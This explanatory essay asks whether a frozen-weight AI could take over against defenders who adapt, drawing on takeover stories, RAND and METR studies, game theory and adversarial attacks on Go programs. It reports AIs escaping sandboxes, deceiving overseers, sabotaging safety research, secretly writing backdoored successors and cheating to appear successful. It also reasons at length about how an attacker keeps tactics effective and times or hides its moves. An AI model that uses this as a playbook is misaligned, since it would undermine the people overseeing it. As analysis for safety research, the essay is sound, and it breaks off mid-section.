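# Adaptive human defenders and whether AI takeover requires learning mid-campaign

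## What is a frozen AI, and why might defenders who learn defeat it?

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI, or a group of AIs, gains lasting control over people and institutions against their will. In some accounts this happens in a single decisive stroke, and in others through a campaign, meaning an attempt that lasts long enough for the defenders to notice it and respond at least once. During a campaign, the defenders investigate, repair the weaknesses they find and change their tactics. The AI may not be able to change in the same way, because the companies that build language models normally fix the models' internals before release. Whether such a system could still win without learning new skills during the campaign depends partly on what exactly is fixed.

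### How a model gets its abilities, and why they then stay put

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences another, and together the weights determine how the model responds to any input. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them little by little until the network does something useful, as the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn* (2026).

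The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. Given a passage from a huge collection of text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

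Then the training stops, and the model is frozen. Every copy the company releases has the same weights, and nothing a user types changes them, not even telling the model that it did a good job.

Companies have several reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. A network stores what it has learned across all its connections, so training on new material tends to overwrite the old. Researchers first saw this problem in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and named it catastrophic forgetting. It is also often unclear what a model should learn from a given conversation, and malicious users could deliberately teach it bad lessons. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (Knoche, 2026) explains that companies also save money by running many users' requests through one shared set of weights at once, which they couldn't do if each user had separate weights.

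Safety testing also relies on frozen weights. If the model cannot change after the tests, the results still describe the model people use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), part of a series of essays on AI agents that learn in use, calls this a last-mover advantage, because the safety measures come after the model has finished learning and it cannot learn to get around them. Harmful information is also easier to remove when it is stored outside the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that someone can delete a stored document that a system draws harmful information from, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

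A frozen model can still do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, stress that the model was identical before and after the break-in, and conclude that it learned nothing. They are right that the weights did not change, but that doesn't settle what the same model could do on a second attempt with a written record of the first.

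### What can change while the weights do not

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's request, the conversation so far and any supplied documents. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, by Knoche's comparison, and several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour that comes from the text in the window, with no change to the weights. For example, a model can often continue in an unfamiliar notation after seeing a few examples of it.

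A frozen model loses the information in its context window when the session ends. Knoche compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but cannot form lasting new ones. Such patients rely on diaries and notebooks, and AI developers use much the same remedy, letting the model save notes to files and loading them into the context window next time. They also wrap the model in a scaffold, ordinary software that decides when to call the model, what to show it and what to do with its output. The scaffold can give the model tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and some models can write new tools for themselves. A model that works through a task in a loop like this is an AI agent. Developers, or the agent itself, can change its notes, tools and scaffold at any time without changing the model's weights.

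Calling an AI "frozen" can mean very different things, and arguments about takeover go wrong when they switch between these meanings. The most rigid kind of system follows a script of fixed moves, like a fraudster who sends the same email to every address on a list regardless of the replies. A fixed program that reacts is already much harder to deal with. An ordinary chess engine's code does not change during a game, yet the engine responds to each move its opponent makes. However, it has no record that this opponent fell for a certain trap yesterday. A model that takes notes does have that record, because its weights stay the same but it starts each day with the previous day's notes in its context window. In a model whose weights change, experience alters the network itself, so the model can use a new skill without consulting notes.

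Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues formalize most of these distinctions in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026). They treat a system's output as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the present input and z is the system's internal state, which can include earlier exchanges, stored notes and the weights. In-context learning changes z until the session ends, while changes to the notes or weights carry over to later sessions. They call a system "frozen" only if z never changes. Its output still depends on x, so even this system does not follow a fixed script. Most other writers use "frozen" more loosely, for any model whose weights stay the same in use, with or without notes, and this is the sense that matters for takeover.

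Researchers can measure the difference between reacting and remembering. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) is a set of tests in which the tasks share some hidden regularity, such as an opponent's strategy in a game. However well a system plays, it can discover the regularity only if it carries information from one task to the next.

### Continual learning

The series that includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* supplied a definition in August 2026. An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, that is, while people are using it. That is close to a yes-or-no matter. How good an agent is at continual learning is a matter of degree, and the definition gives three marks of an effective continual learner:

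- it undergoes such updates constantly;
- it gains useful new knowledge and capabilities from them efficiently;
- it does not, in the process, suffer catastrophic forgetting of what it could already do.

A model adapts poorly if its developer retrains it only once a year, or if it needs ten thousand examples to learn what a person learns from three.

The updates can go into the context window, stored memories, scaffold or tools instead of the weights. They are "persistent" if they last long enough to be useful, so six months is enough for a six-month campaign. A model with frozen weights can therefore be a continual learner, though a weak one. This means that whether takeover requires learning during the campaign is a separate question from whether it requires changing the weights, since an AI might need to learn without needing weight updates.

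The best-known complaint about the lack of this ability comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He asked the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written instructions to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice, and that language models do not get better over time in this way. He granted that a model improves within a session. After he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, its next suggestions were good, but the improvement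 was lost when the session ended. Models have become far more capable since June 2025, but the one that Riemer and Peter described a year later still had fixed weights.

### The argument

Patel was writing about office work. Set his complaint beside the picture of a long campaign, though, and an argument about takeover suggests itself:

1. Takeover takes a long time.
2. In that time, defenders change what they do.
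3. A fixed playbook, meaning a fixed set of tactics, then loses its value.
4. A frozen model's playbook is fixed.
5. So a frozen model fails at takeover unless it learns.

No single author seems to have made the whole argument, which combines claims that people made for other purposes. The claim that defenders adapt draws partly on *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His team began from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. The team was studying extinction, and could not rule it out. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, lets the leading AI's powers grow greatly while everyone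 else's capacity for defence stays roughly the same.

The claim that a frozen model has a fixed playbook draws on Patel, on Riemer and Peter, and on Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that a language model's real understanding has to be in its weights. None of these writers argues that a fixed playbook loses its value against people who study it, so support for that step has to come from game theory and past conflicts.

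*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* comes closest to the full argument, but approaches it from the opposite direction. It warns that agents that learn in use will be more likely to find out how to subvert the latest safeguards and monitoring systems. If so, there is somewhat less reason to worry about frozen agents.

An attacker's playbook can lose value throughout a campaign and still last long enough to win. The countermeasure cycle is the time from the first use of a tactic to the wide use of a working countermeasure. Suppose an attacker has n tactics, uses them one after another, and gets T days out of each before the countermeasure arrives. The playbook then lasts about n × T days. Ten tactics at thirty days each last three hundred days, so an attacker who needs only two hundred wins before running out. This estimate is generous to the attacker in one way, because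 a single countermeasure can defeat several tactics at once. The frozen model's prospects depend on n, T and the time it needs to win, and the premises don't include a figure for any of them.

### Where the replies attack it

One reply is that takeover might not take long, so the AI could finish before defenders adapt. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the classic version, which it associates with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. That is too fast for defenders to complete any cycle of countermeasures. But this scenario doesn't fit a frozen model well, because the speed comes from the system repeatedly improving itself. The reply works only if the improvement ends before the campaign begins, or if a model that never improves itself can still be fast enough.

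Contrary to the second premise, people also often fail to adapt. Defenders may not notice the attack, may disagree about what they are seeing, or may know the remedy and not apply it. In the arithmetic, T becomes very long. An attacker can make this more likely by hiding, because defenders cannot design a countermeasure to a tactic they have not seen. Vermeer's team counted the ability to persuade humans to help, and to conceal its actions for long enough, among the four things an AI would need to cause extinction.

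Someone can accept the first two premises and still reject the third, that a fixed playbook loses its value. If n is enormous, the playbook may be broad enough to keep working. Pretraining has already put more facts and skills into a leading model than a person could acquire in several lifetimes, and companies deliberately add more. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to "bake in" skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel takes this effort as a sign that models do not learn as people do. For takeover, however, it doesn't matter whether an AI learned a skill on the job or in training the year before, as long as it has the skill it needs. Byrnes has long argued that language models have deep limits, but in a comment on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) he wrote that they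 might still be powerful enough for a successful coup against humanity. He expected that they would not be, but without much confidence.

The fourth premise is the easiest to get wrong, because a model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. Patel's own experience of a model that improved after four paragraphs is a small counterexample, and an agent that keeps a file on which of its methods the defenders have blocked would be a larger one. The premise is true of a script, but it is true of a model with notes and tools only if the playbook already contained, in effect, whatever the model can work out from its notes. Byrnes thinks something close to that condition holds. Alex Mallen, replying to him, thinks a model could build up new understanding by writing explanations to itself.

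Finally, the AI could be retrained. This reply is consistent with every premise, since the conclusion makes an exception for a model that learns. In *AI 2027*, developers get to full learning in use by adding a round of fine-tuning on fresh real-world data every week, and later every day, according to a comment by one of its writers on Patel's June 2025 essay. Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, already does something similar, and has updated the weights of its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. But Cursor does this on its own machines and for its own ends, and in a takeover the company would presumably be among the defenders. Without the company's help, an AI would need chips, data and a way to tell good results from bad. How much it would need depends on the size of the change. Riemer and Peter say that making a model smarter takes tens of thousands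 of specialist chips. A low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model, takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer, though it suits small adjustments better than large new skills.

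## Which takeover scenarios would give defenders time to adapt?

Writers have imagined AI takeovers that last anything from days to several years, but how long a takeover lasts doesn't by itself show how much time defenders have to adapt. Their time starts when they notice something to counter and ends when they lose the power to use a countermeasure. Most of the published scenarios are stories, which aren't evidence that anything would happen, but their writers have had to decide when people notice, what they do next and what the AI can do about it.

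### Stories of a long campaign

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models continuously from January 2027, updating the weights every day with data that the previous day's version produced. By September, 300,000 copies of its newest model, Agent-4, are running at about fifty times human thinking speed and secretly working to make the next model loyal to Agent-4.

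The company finds out that same month. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been sabotaging it. Detectors trained to recognise certain kinds of thinking inside the network also keep flagging deception and takeover. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The team's remedy is to stop using Agent-4 and go back to the previous model. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 with some quick fixes, which make the warning signs go away.

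In the story, people last have a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, about three months after the discovery. The killing starts only in mid-2030, when AIs already control the factories and weapons and make most of the government's decisions. The campaign lasts almost three years, but defence is possible for only one short period. The defenders have a countermeasure during that period and lose the chance to use it because of a vote. In a second ending, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

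It is hard to say how much the AI's learning matters to this outcome. Daily training made Agent-4 capable, and the next model, Agent-5, is a new system built mid-campaign. But Agent-5 then wins over officials through ordinary lobbying, and Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that the plot would still work if it lobbied no better than a typical corporate lobbyist. They think Agent-2, an earlier and weaker model, could probably escape and copy itself, but they are unsure how well it would do over the following weeks.

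Discovery comes much later in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the timings. An AI called Sable spends one night on mathematics problems and arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen them in later versions. Days later, its developer releases it to corporate customers. Sable steals a copy of its own weights, runs it on 2,000 unmonitored chips, and spends about five months gaining money, human helpers and access to laboratories, and sabotaging rival AI projects. Then a cancer-causing virus it designed escapes from a San Francisco institute.

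People notice the virus but not Sable. The authorities arrest a researcher who made the virus at an AI's suggestion. The world then adapts about as fast as anyone could hope. Every available chip is used to design a personal treatment for each patient, and within a week researchers halve the time each treatment takes. But the program designing the treatments is Sable-mini, whose weights Sable secretly wrote. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and people no longer object to automating the work the dead used to do.

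In the book, the AI Sable has a humanlike long-term memory that lets it learn and remember what it has learned, according to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which lists the changes made for a video retelling. The 40-minute video leaves out the memory to keep the plot simple, but Sable fine-tunes its own weights in that version. The book's Sable does not become much more intelligent for most of the three years, because more training might change its goals and it can't yet redesign itself by hand. It relies instead on its memory and a specialist biomedical model that it builds. It reaches superintelligence only at the end, when the human population is already shrinking.

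The three years are not a forecast either. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, the authors say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and that Sable could just as plausibly have made itself superintelligent at the start. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, chose a timeline between these two for his 2025 story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*.

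### Takeover by numbers, and AIs that copy themselves

An AI might not need to be cleverer than people to take over if there were enough copies of it. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Estimates in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecasting report imply that the computers used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. In this scenario, the copies take jobs throughout the economy and mostly behave well until enough of them can act together.

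This scenario has no timetable. People see scattered incidents, much as a government does before a revolution, and for a while they could still shut down the few sites that hold most of the servers. This gets harder once the AIs have servers elsewhere, perhaps rented by human allies so that they look like ordinary human property. The premise implies that the AIs can learn, although learning seems to play no part in the events described, because an AI that can do whatever a person can do from a computer can presumably also pick up a new job over several months. The models Patel complained about do not fit that description, however many copies a company runs.

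METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has studied the smaller threat of AI agents that copy and support themselves outside their developers' control. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR found that such agents could earn a lot of money in existing scam markets and get hold of specialist chips, and that the authorities probably could not shut down hidden groups of them. So defenders might know for years that the agents existed and still be unable to remove them. Yet METR gave this threat a lower priority in its testing than more general abilities, including the ability to adapt.

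METR has since examined the agents that AI companies use internally. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, the agents in use in February and March 2026 could have started a small unauthorised operation inside a company, but it would probably have failed once people actively investigated. The agents could not reliably hide extensive tampering with logs or keep going after being detected. They also showed no sign of seeking power over the long term. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* instead describes agents that cheat because developers train them to be very aggressive about appearing to have solved a problem.

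This is better evidence than any story, and it favours the defenders, though only for the models of early 2026. Tests of self-copying favour the attacker, but they are weaker evidence because in the experiment covered by Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the researchers had deliberately put weaknesses into the target servers. As late as September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cited that year's International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An attacker needs most of these abilities after the defenders start to respond.

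### RAND's extinction study

Vermeer's team at RAND put human adaptability to a more systematic test. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, looked for a way to disprove its own hypothesis that AI could not wipe people out. It did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could. Vermeer's article in Scientific American describes three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would be a catastrophe but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.
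- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them.
- **Climate change.** People could survive ordinary warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. They could not survive a few hundred megatons of certain much stronger greenhouse gases, if an AI managed to have these made without international monitors stopping it.

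In two of the three scenarios, people survive by isolating themselves or migrating. Vermeer's team therefore held that an AI would need to follow up its first attack, which would bring down society without killing everyone. The AI would then have to kill the survivors with no human workers left to keep it running. The team thought an AI would need four capabilities: an objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and stay hidden, and the ability to keep operating without people. They concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps by accident.

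The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that conquerors seldom kill everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A commenter objected that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only extinction, and said the critics should offer a concrete plan that would work.

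The commenter is right about what RAND studied, but the critics are right about takeover, because extinction requires much more than takeover does. A village that sits out a pandemic on a remote island has defeated an attempt at extinction without stopping an AI from ruling everywhere else. RAND's results show that people are good at staying alive, which is a different skill from finding an attacker and shutting it down. The Dutch example has a weakness, though. A German army was already in the country when Rotterdam burned, and the occupation ended after five years because the Allies won the war. An AI would need some equivalent of that army before a small number of deaths could make people give up.

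### Would faulty AIs attack too early?

If there are many hostile AIs, the most overconfident one will attack first, without waiting until it is ready as the AI does in takeover stories. Its attack will probably fail and become what safety researchers call a warning shot, showing everyone else that the danger is real.

This effect could be strong. Suppose a successful takeover needs ten years of preparation, and a thousand AIs each estimate that figure independently and attack when they think they are ready. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The lowest estimate will usually be under four years, so the first attack comes more than six years too soon. Even with only ten AIs, the chance that none attacks early is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, because each is as likely to guess too low as too high. Waiting indefinitely is also risky for an AI,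 since its developer may replace it or a rival may act first. A failed attack lets the defenders observe the real opponent, which Sable's victims never could.

The calculation works only if the AIs judge independently. A hundred thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same estimate, so together they count as roughly one guesser. With three independent guessers, the chance that none of them moves early rises to one in eight. An AI might also insist on a wide margin of safety. Agent-4 never tries to break out of its data centre, because it expects to gain more by being trusted.

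A better reply is that warnings will come but may not help much. OpenBrain's committee voted to continue despite a warning. If the first attacks are very inept, they may even reassure people, and defences built against them may fail against a competent attacker. Developers will probably train the next model on text that includes news of the failed attack and how people stopped it, so a later AI could start with that knowledge even if its own weights never change after release. Still, people seem unlikely to ignore a series of attacks, each stronger than the last. Warning shots help most if AI improves slowly enough for such a series to happen.

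### Counting the rounds

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a campaign lasts two years (104 weeks), the defenders notice it on the first day, and each round of countermeasures takes six weeks. The defenders then get about 17 rounds. If each round closes off a fifth of the tactics the attacker has left, about 2 percent of the original tactics (0.8¹⁷) remain at the end.

Now let the attacker add one new tactic in every round. If it has *N* tactics before a round, it has 0.8*N* + 1 afterwards. The stock stops shrinking when the fifth it loses equals the one it gains, which happens at five tactics. Starting from 100 tactics, the two attackers compare like this:

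| Rounds completed | Tactics left, none added | Tactics left, one added per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 64 | 66 |
| 5 | 33 | 36 |
| 10 | 11 | 15 |
| 17 | 2 | 7 |

Learning makes almost no difference at first. In *AI 2027*, the defenders would have time for about two rounds between the discovery of Agent-4 and the end of 2027, and after two rounds an attacker that learns is barely ahead of one that doesn't. Sable's first five months contain no rounds because nobody is looking for it, and a single simultaneous strike would also leave none. Learning matters in a long, open contest, where the stock of an attacker that doesn't learn runs down towards zero, while the stock of one that does levels off at five.

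The speed of the defence affects how many tactics the attacker has left more than learning does. If each defensive cycle takes six months instead of six weeks, the defenders complete only four rounds in two years, and an attacker that learns no new tactics still has 41 of its original 100. The number of tactics left doesn't determine who wins, though, since two are enough if one of them is decisive.

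The most doubtful number is the share of the attacker's remaining tactics that defenders block, one fifth. To block that many, they must stop some tactics the attacker has not yet used, which they can do only if its past moves help them predict its future ones.

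## Can a fixed strategy be beaten by opponents who study it?

Game theorists measure how much a player can lose by being predictable, and AI researchers have used this measure to test programs that play Go, poker and other games. Some of these programs beat top professionals with a strategy that never changed, but others that were just as strong against people lost nearly every game to an opponent trained specifically against them.

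### What predictability costs

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A strategy is a complete plan for playing, and it can include random choices. Let u(s, t) be the average amount per round that a player using strategy s wins from an opponent using strategy t. The opponent's best response to s is the strategy that makes this amount as small as possible:

BR(s) = the t that minimises u(s, t)

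The value of the game, v, is the average that a perfect player can be sure of, whatever the opponent does. The exploitability of s is how far below v a best response can push the player:

E(s) = v − minₜ u(s, t)

The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, since neither side has an advantage. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner 1, and a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this player averages

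0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.25

Against the same player, always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose an average of 0.25 a round. Paper is therefore the best response, and the strategy's exploitability is 0.25. If the player instead chooses each move a third of the time, every reply breaks even on average, so the exploitability is zero.

The opponent can notice the habit quickly, because after 36 rounds the gap between playing rock half the time and a third of the time is about twice a typical chance fluctuation. But an opponent who switches to constant paper becomes predictable too, and would lose a point per round to scissors. Brown and Sandholm (2019) warn in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that exploiting someone's weaknesses nearly always opens up weaknesses of one's own. Even a fixed script could exploit this by playing rock often for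 a hundred rounds and then switching to scissors.

### Why perfect play needs no learning

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game

maxₛ minₜ u(s, t) = minₜ maxₛ u(s, t) = v

On the left, the player commits to a strategy first and the opponent replies knowing it. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so a perfect player could publish its strategy in advance without losing anything. If s* is an equilibrium strategy, then u(s*, t) ≥ v for every t, including any t an opponent might find after years of study. Only the result of each random choice has to stay secret until the player makes the move.

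This guarantee is of limited use to an attacker. If the game favours the other side, v is negative, and perfect play only keeps the losses as small as possible. An AI that started a campaign from a weak enough position would lose even with a strategy that nobody could exploit. The guarantee fails with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but players who each find an equilibrium separately will probably choose different ones and end up unevenly spaced. A takeover would involve companies, governments and perhaps several AIs, so it isn't a two-player game, and it isn't zero-sum either.

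The equilibrium is also hard to find in large games. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to solve the game exactly, so developers use self-play, which trains a program on games against copies of itself. This can go wrong when strategies beat each other in a cycle. A program that learns only to beat its latest version could go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, defeating its predecessor every time without getting any better.

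One remedy is to average the strategies from the whole history of training, which in this example means playing each move a third of the time. The strongest poker programs do this with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, whose average strategy provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Most self-play programs for other games have no such guarantee. Some researchers hoped that cycles would matter less among very strong players, because a better player would beat a worse one.

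### How a fixed program can adapt

The multiplicative-weights method is a simple way for a program with fixed code to learn from experience. The program gives each of its N tactics a score, which starts at 1. (These scores are the "weights" in the method's name and are unrelated to a neural network's weights.) In each round it picks a tactic at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. It then multiplies each tactic's score by e^(ηg), where g is what that tactic would have earned in the round, between 0 and 1, and η is a fixed learning speed.

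The program's regret after T rounds is the total that the best single tactic on the list would have earned, minus the program's own expected total. With η = √(8 ln N / T), this is never more than

√((T ln N) / 2)

In the proof, G is the best tactic's total and P is the program's expected total. The sum of all the scores starts at N and ends at e^(ηG) or more, because the best tactic's score alone reaches that. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, implies that the sum grows in each round by a factor of at most e^(ηp + η²/8), where p is the program's expected earnings in that round. Over T rounds, this gives e^(ηG) ≤ N × e^(ηP + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives G − P ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and the chosen η makes the right-hand side equal to the bound.

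With ten tactics, the average regret is at most about 0.03 per round over 1,000 rounds. Over 20 rounds it could be as high as 0.24, which is a lot when a round is worth at most 1. The bound holds even against an opponent who knows exactly how the program works. It depends only weakly on the number of tactics, and with a million instead of ten, the limit over 1,000 rounds rises to just 0.08. So a fixed program with a very long list of tactics can find out which ones still work if it gets enough rounds. The imaginary two-year campaign with 17 rounds of countermeasures would hardly be enough, since even with ten tactics the bound is then 0.26.

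The method also assumes that the program learns what every tactic would have earned, but an attacker would usually see only the results of the tactics it tried. The best possible guarantee then gets worse roughly with the square root of N, so a long list takes many rounds to explore. Regret compares the program only with the tactics on its list, so if defenders have blocked all ten, the program can have zero regret and still lose every round.

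### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture the other side's stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for an approximate best response to KataGo by training a second program against a frozen copy of it. This attacker could find out what the copy would do in any position but could not see its weights. It practised first on early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. KataGo stands for the frozen AI in a takeover, and the attacker for the people studying it.

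The first successful attack used the rule that a game ends when both players pass. The attacker set up positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

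Training a new attacker against the repaired program produced a completely different attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won over 97 percent of games against KataGo with enough look-ahead to be superhuman, and training it took about 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo. Even when KataGo searched through ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

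The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Such cycles were supposed to disappear once programs became very strong. KataGo had never learned about the ring from self-play because its copies didn't play that way.

As far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited the weakness in the roughly three years that people had been using KataGo. After the computer search found it, a Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to exploit it without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online in more than 90 percent of games, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

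### Attempts to repair the Go program

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings in them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how well this worked in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The defended KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after the team trained the attacker further against the defended version, using 8 percent as much compute as the defence, it won 92 percent of games with a slight variation on the old attack. Another attacker won 91 percent of games with an unrelated trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The developer added examples of both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the team found another ring attack that beat the May version in 56 percent of games.

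The team also ran its own arms race over nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. The team then trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions, using less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the final KataGo. It won 81 percent of its games against the final KataGo, again by capturing a ring. The defence still helped, because this attacker's win rate fell to 4 percent when KataGo searched eight times as many positions per move. The last attacker from the arms race, which had trained for longer, won 42 percent even against a much deeper search.

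KataGo did not learn to stop the ring attack in general. To a human player, the attack's variants look much alike and are about equally easy to stop, but a KataGo that had learned to stop one still lost to the next. Replacing its neural network with a vision transformer, which has a different design, did not help either. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness, though they don't rule out a deeper problem with neural networks.

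In the nine-round arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. KataGo still lost because each version had to stop learning before the next attacker began. By the same logic, a takeover AI that could retrain after each countermeasure might recover with little compute, while one that couldn't retrain would have to rely on whatever its last round of training had covered.

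### Training against many different opponents

A developer can also try to prepare a program for more kinds of opponent before freezing it. In population-based training, the program plays against a group of opponents instead of only itself. One version, policy-space response oracles, starts with a few strategies and works out how each does against the others. It then calculates a good mixture of them, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, adds it to the group and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a group containing only rock would soon gain paper and then scissors. Once the group has all three, the best mixture uses them equally, and training can no longer cycle through them.

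DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy video game StarCraft II, trained in a large league of this kind. Some members tried to beat everyone, while others, called exploiters, looked only for weaknesses in the main players. The main players then had to learn to deal with what the exploiters found. Training against opponents that look for weaknesses means that much of the adaptation happens before release.

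In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training a program against a group of opponents makes it harder to exploit. They used two simple games. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid try to hit each other with a beam of light. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. The researchers trained one program against up to 80 opponents, froze it so that it stopped learning, and trained new attackers against it.

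In Laser Tag, attackers learned to beat a program trained by self-play alone in fewer than 60 percent as many training steps as the program itself had taken. They generally needed more steps when the program had trained against a larger group of opponents, though the results varied a lot between runs. Training against a group also helped in Simple Push, but having more than two opponents made no significant difference. Because every opponent needs training too, using 80 of them takes 81 times as much compute as self-play for the same number of steps. Both games are tiny compared with Go, so the tests show that a variety of opponents can help, but not how much variety a powerful AI would need.

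Even a program that plays at the level of the best humans can still be exploited. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) built an AI called Solly to play a small version of Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how many times a digit appears in everyone's hands combined. Against two elite players who had played for high stakes on Wall Street, Solly won 54 percent of 100 hands, too few to show that either side was better. The researchers then trained other programs for a million steps to exploit frozen copies of Solly. These exploiters earned about 1.0 unit a round against a very early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The most they could have earned by winning every round with a bid was 2. Self-play had removed most of Solly's weaknesses but not all, and 0.25 is a lower limit because a better exploiter might have earned more.

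### Opponents who had no copy to practise on

Thousands of people looked for ways to beat OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2. It had trained by playing itself, with 80 percent of its games against its current version and 20 percent against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. The blog post *openai finals* (2019) quotes a member of OG as saying afterwards that his team would win at least one of five games, and would win "very very reliably" if they could play fifty.

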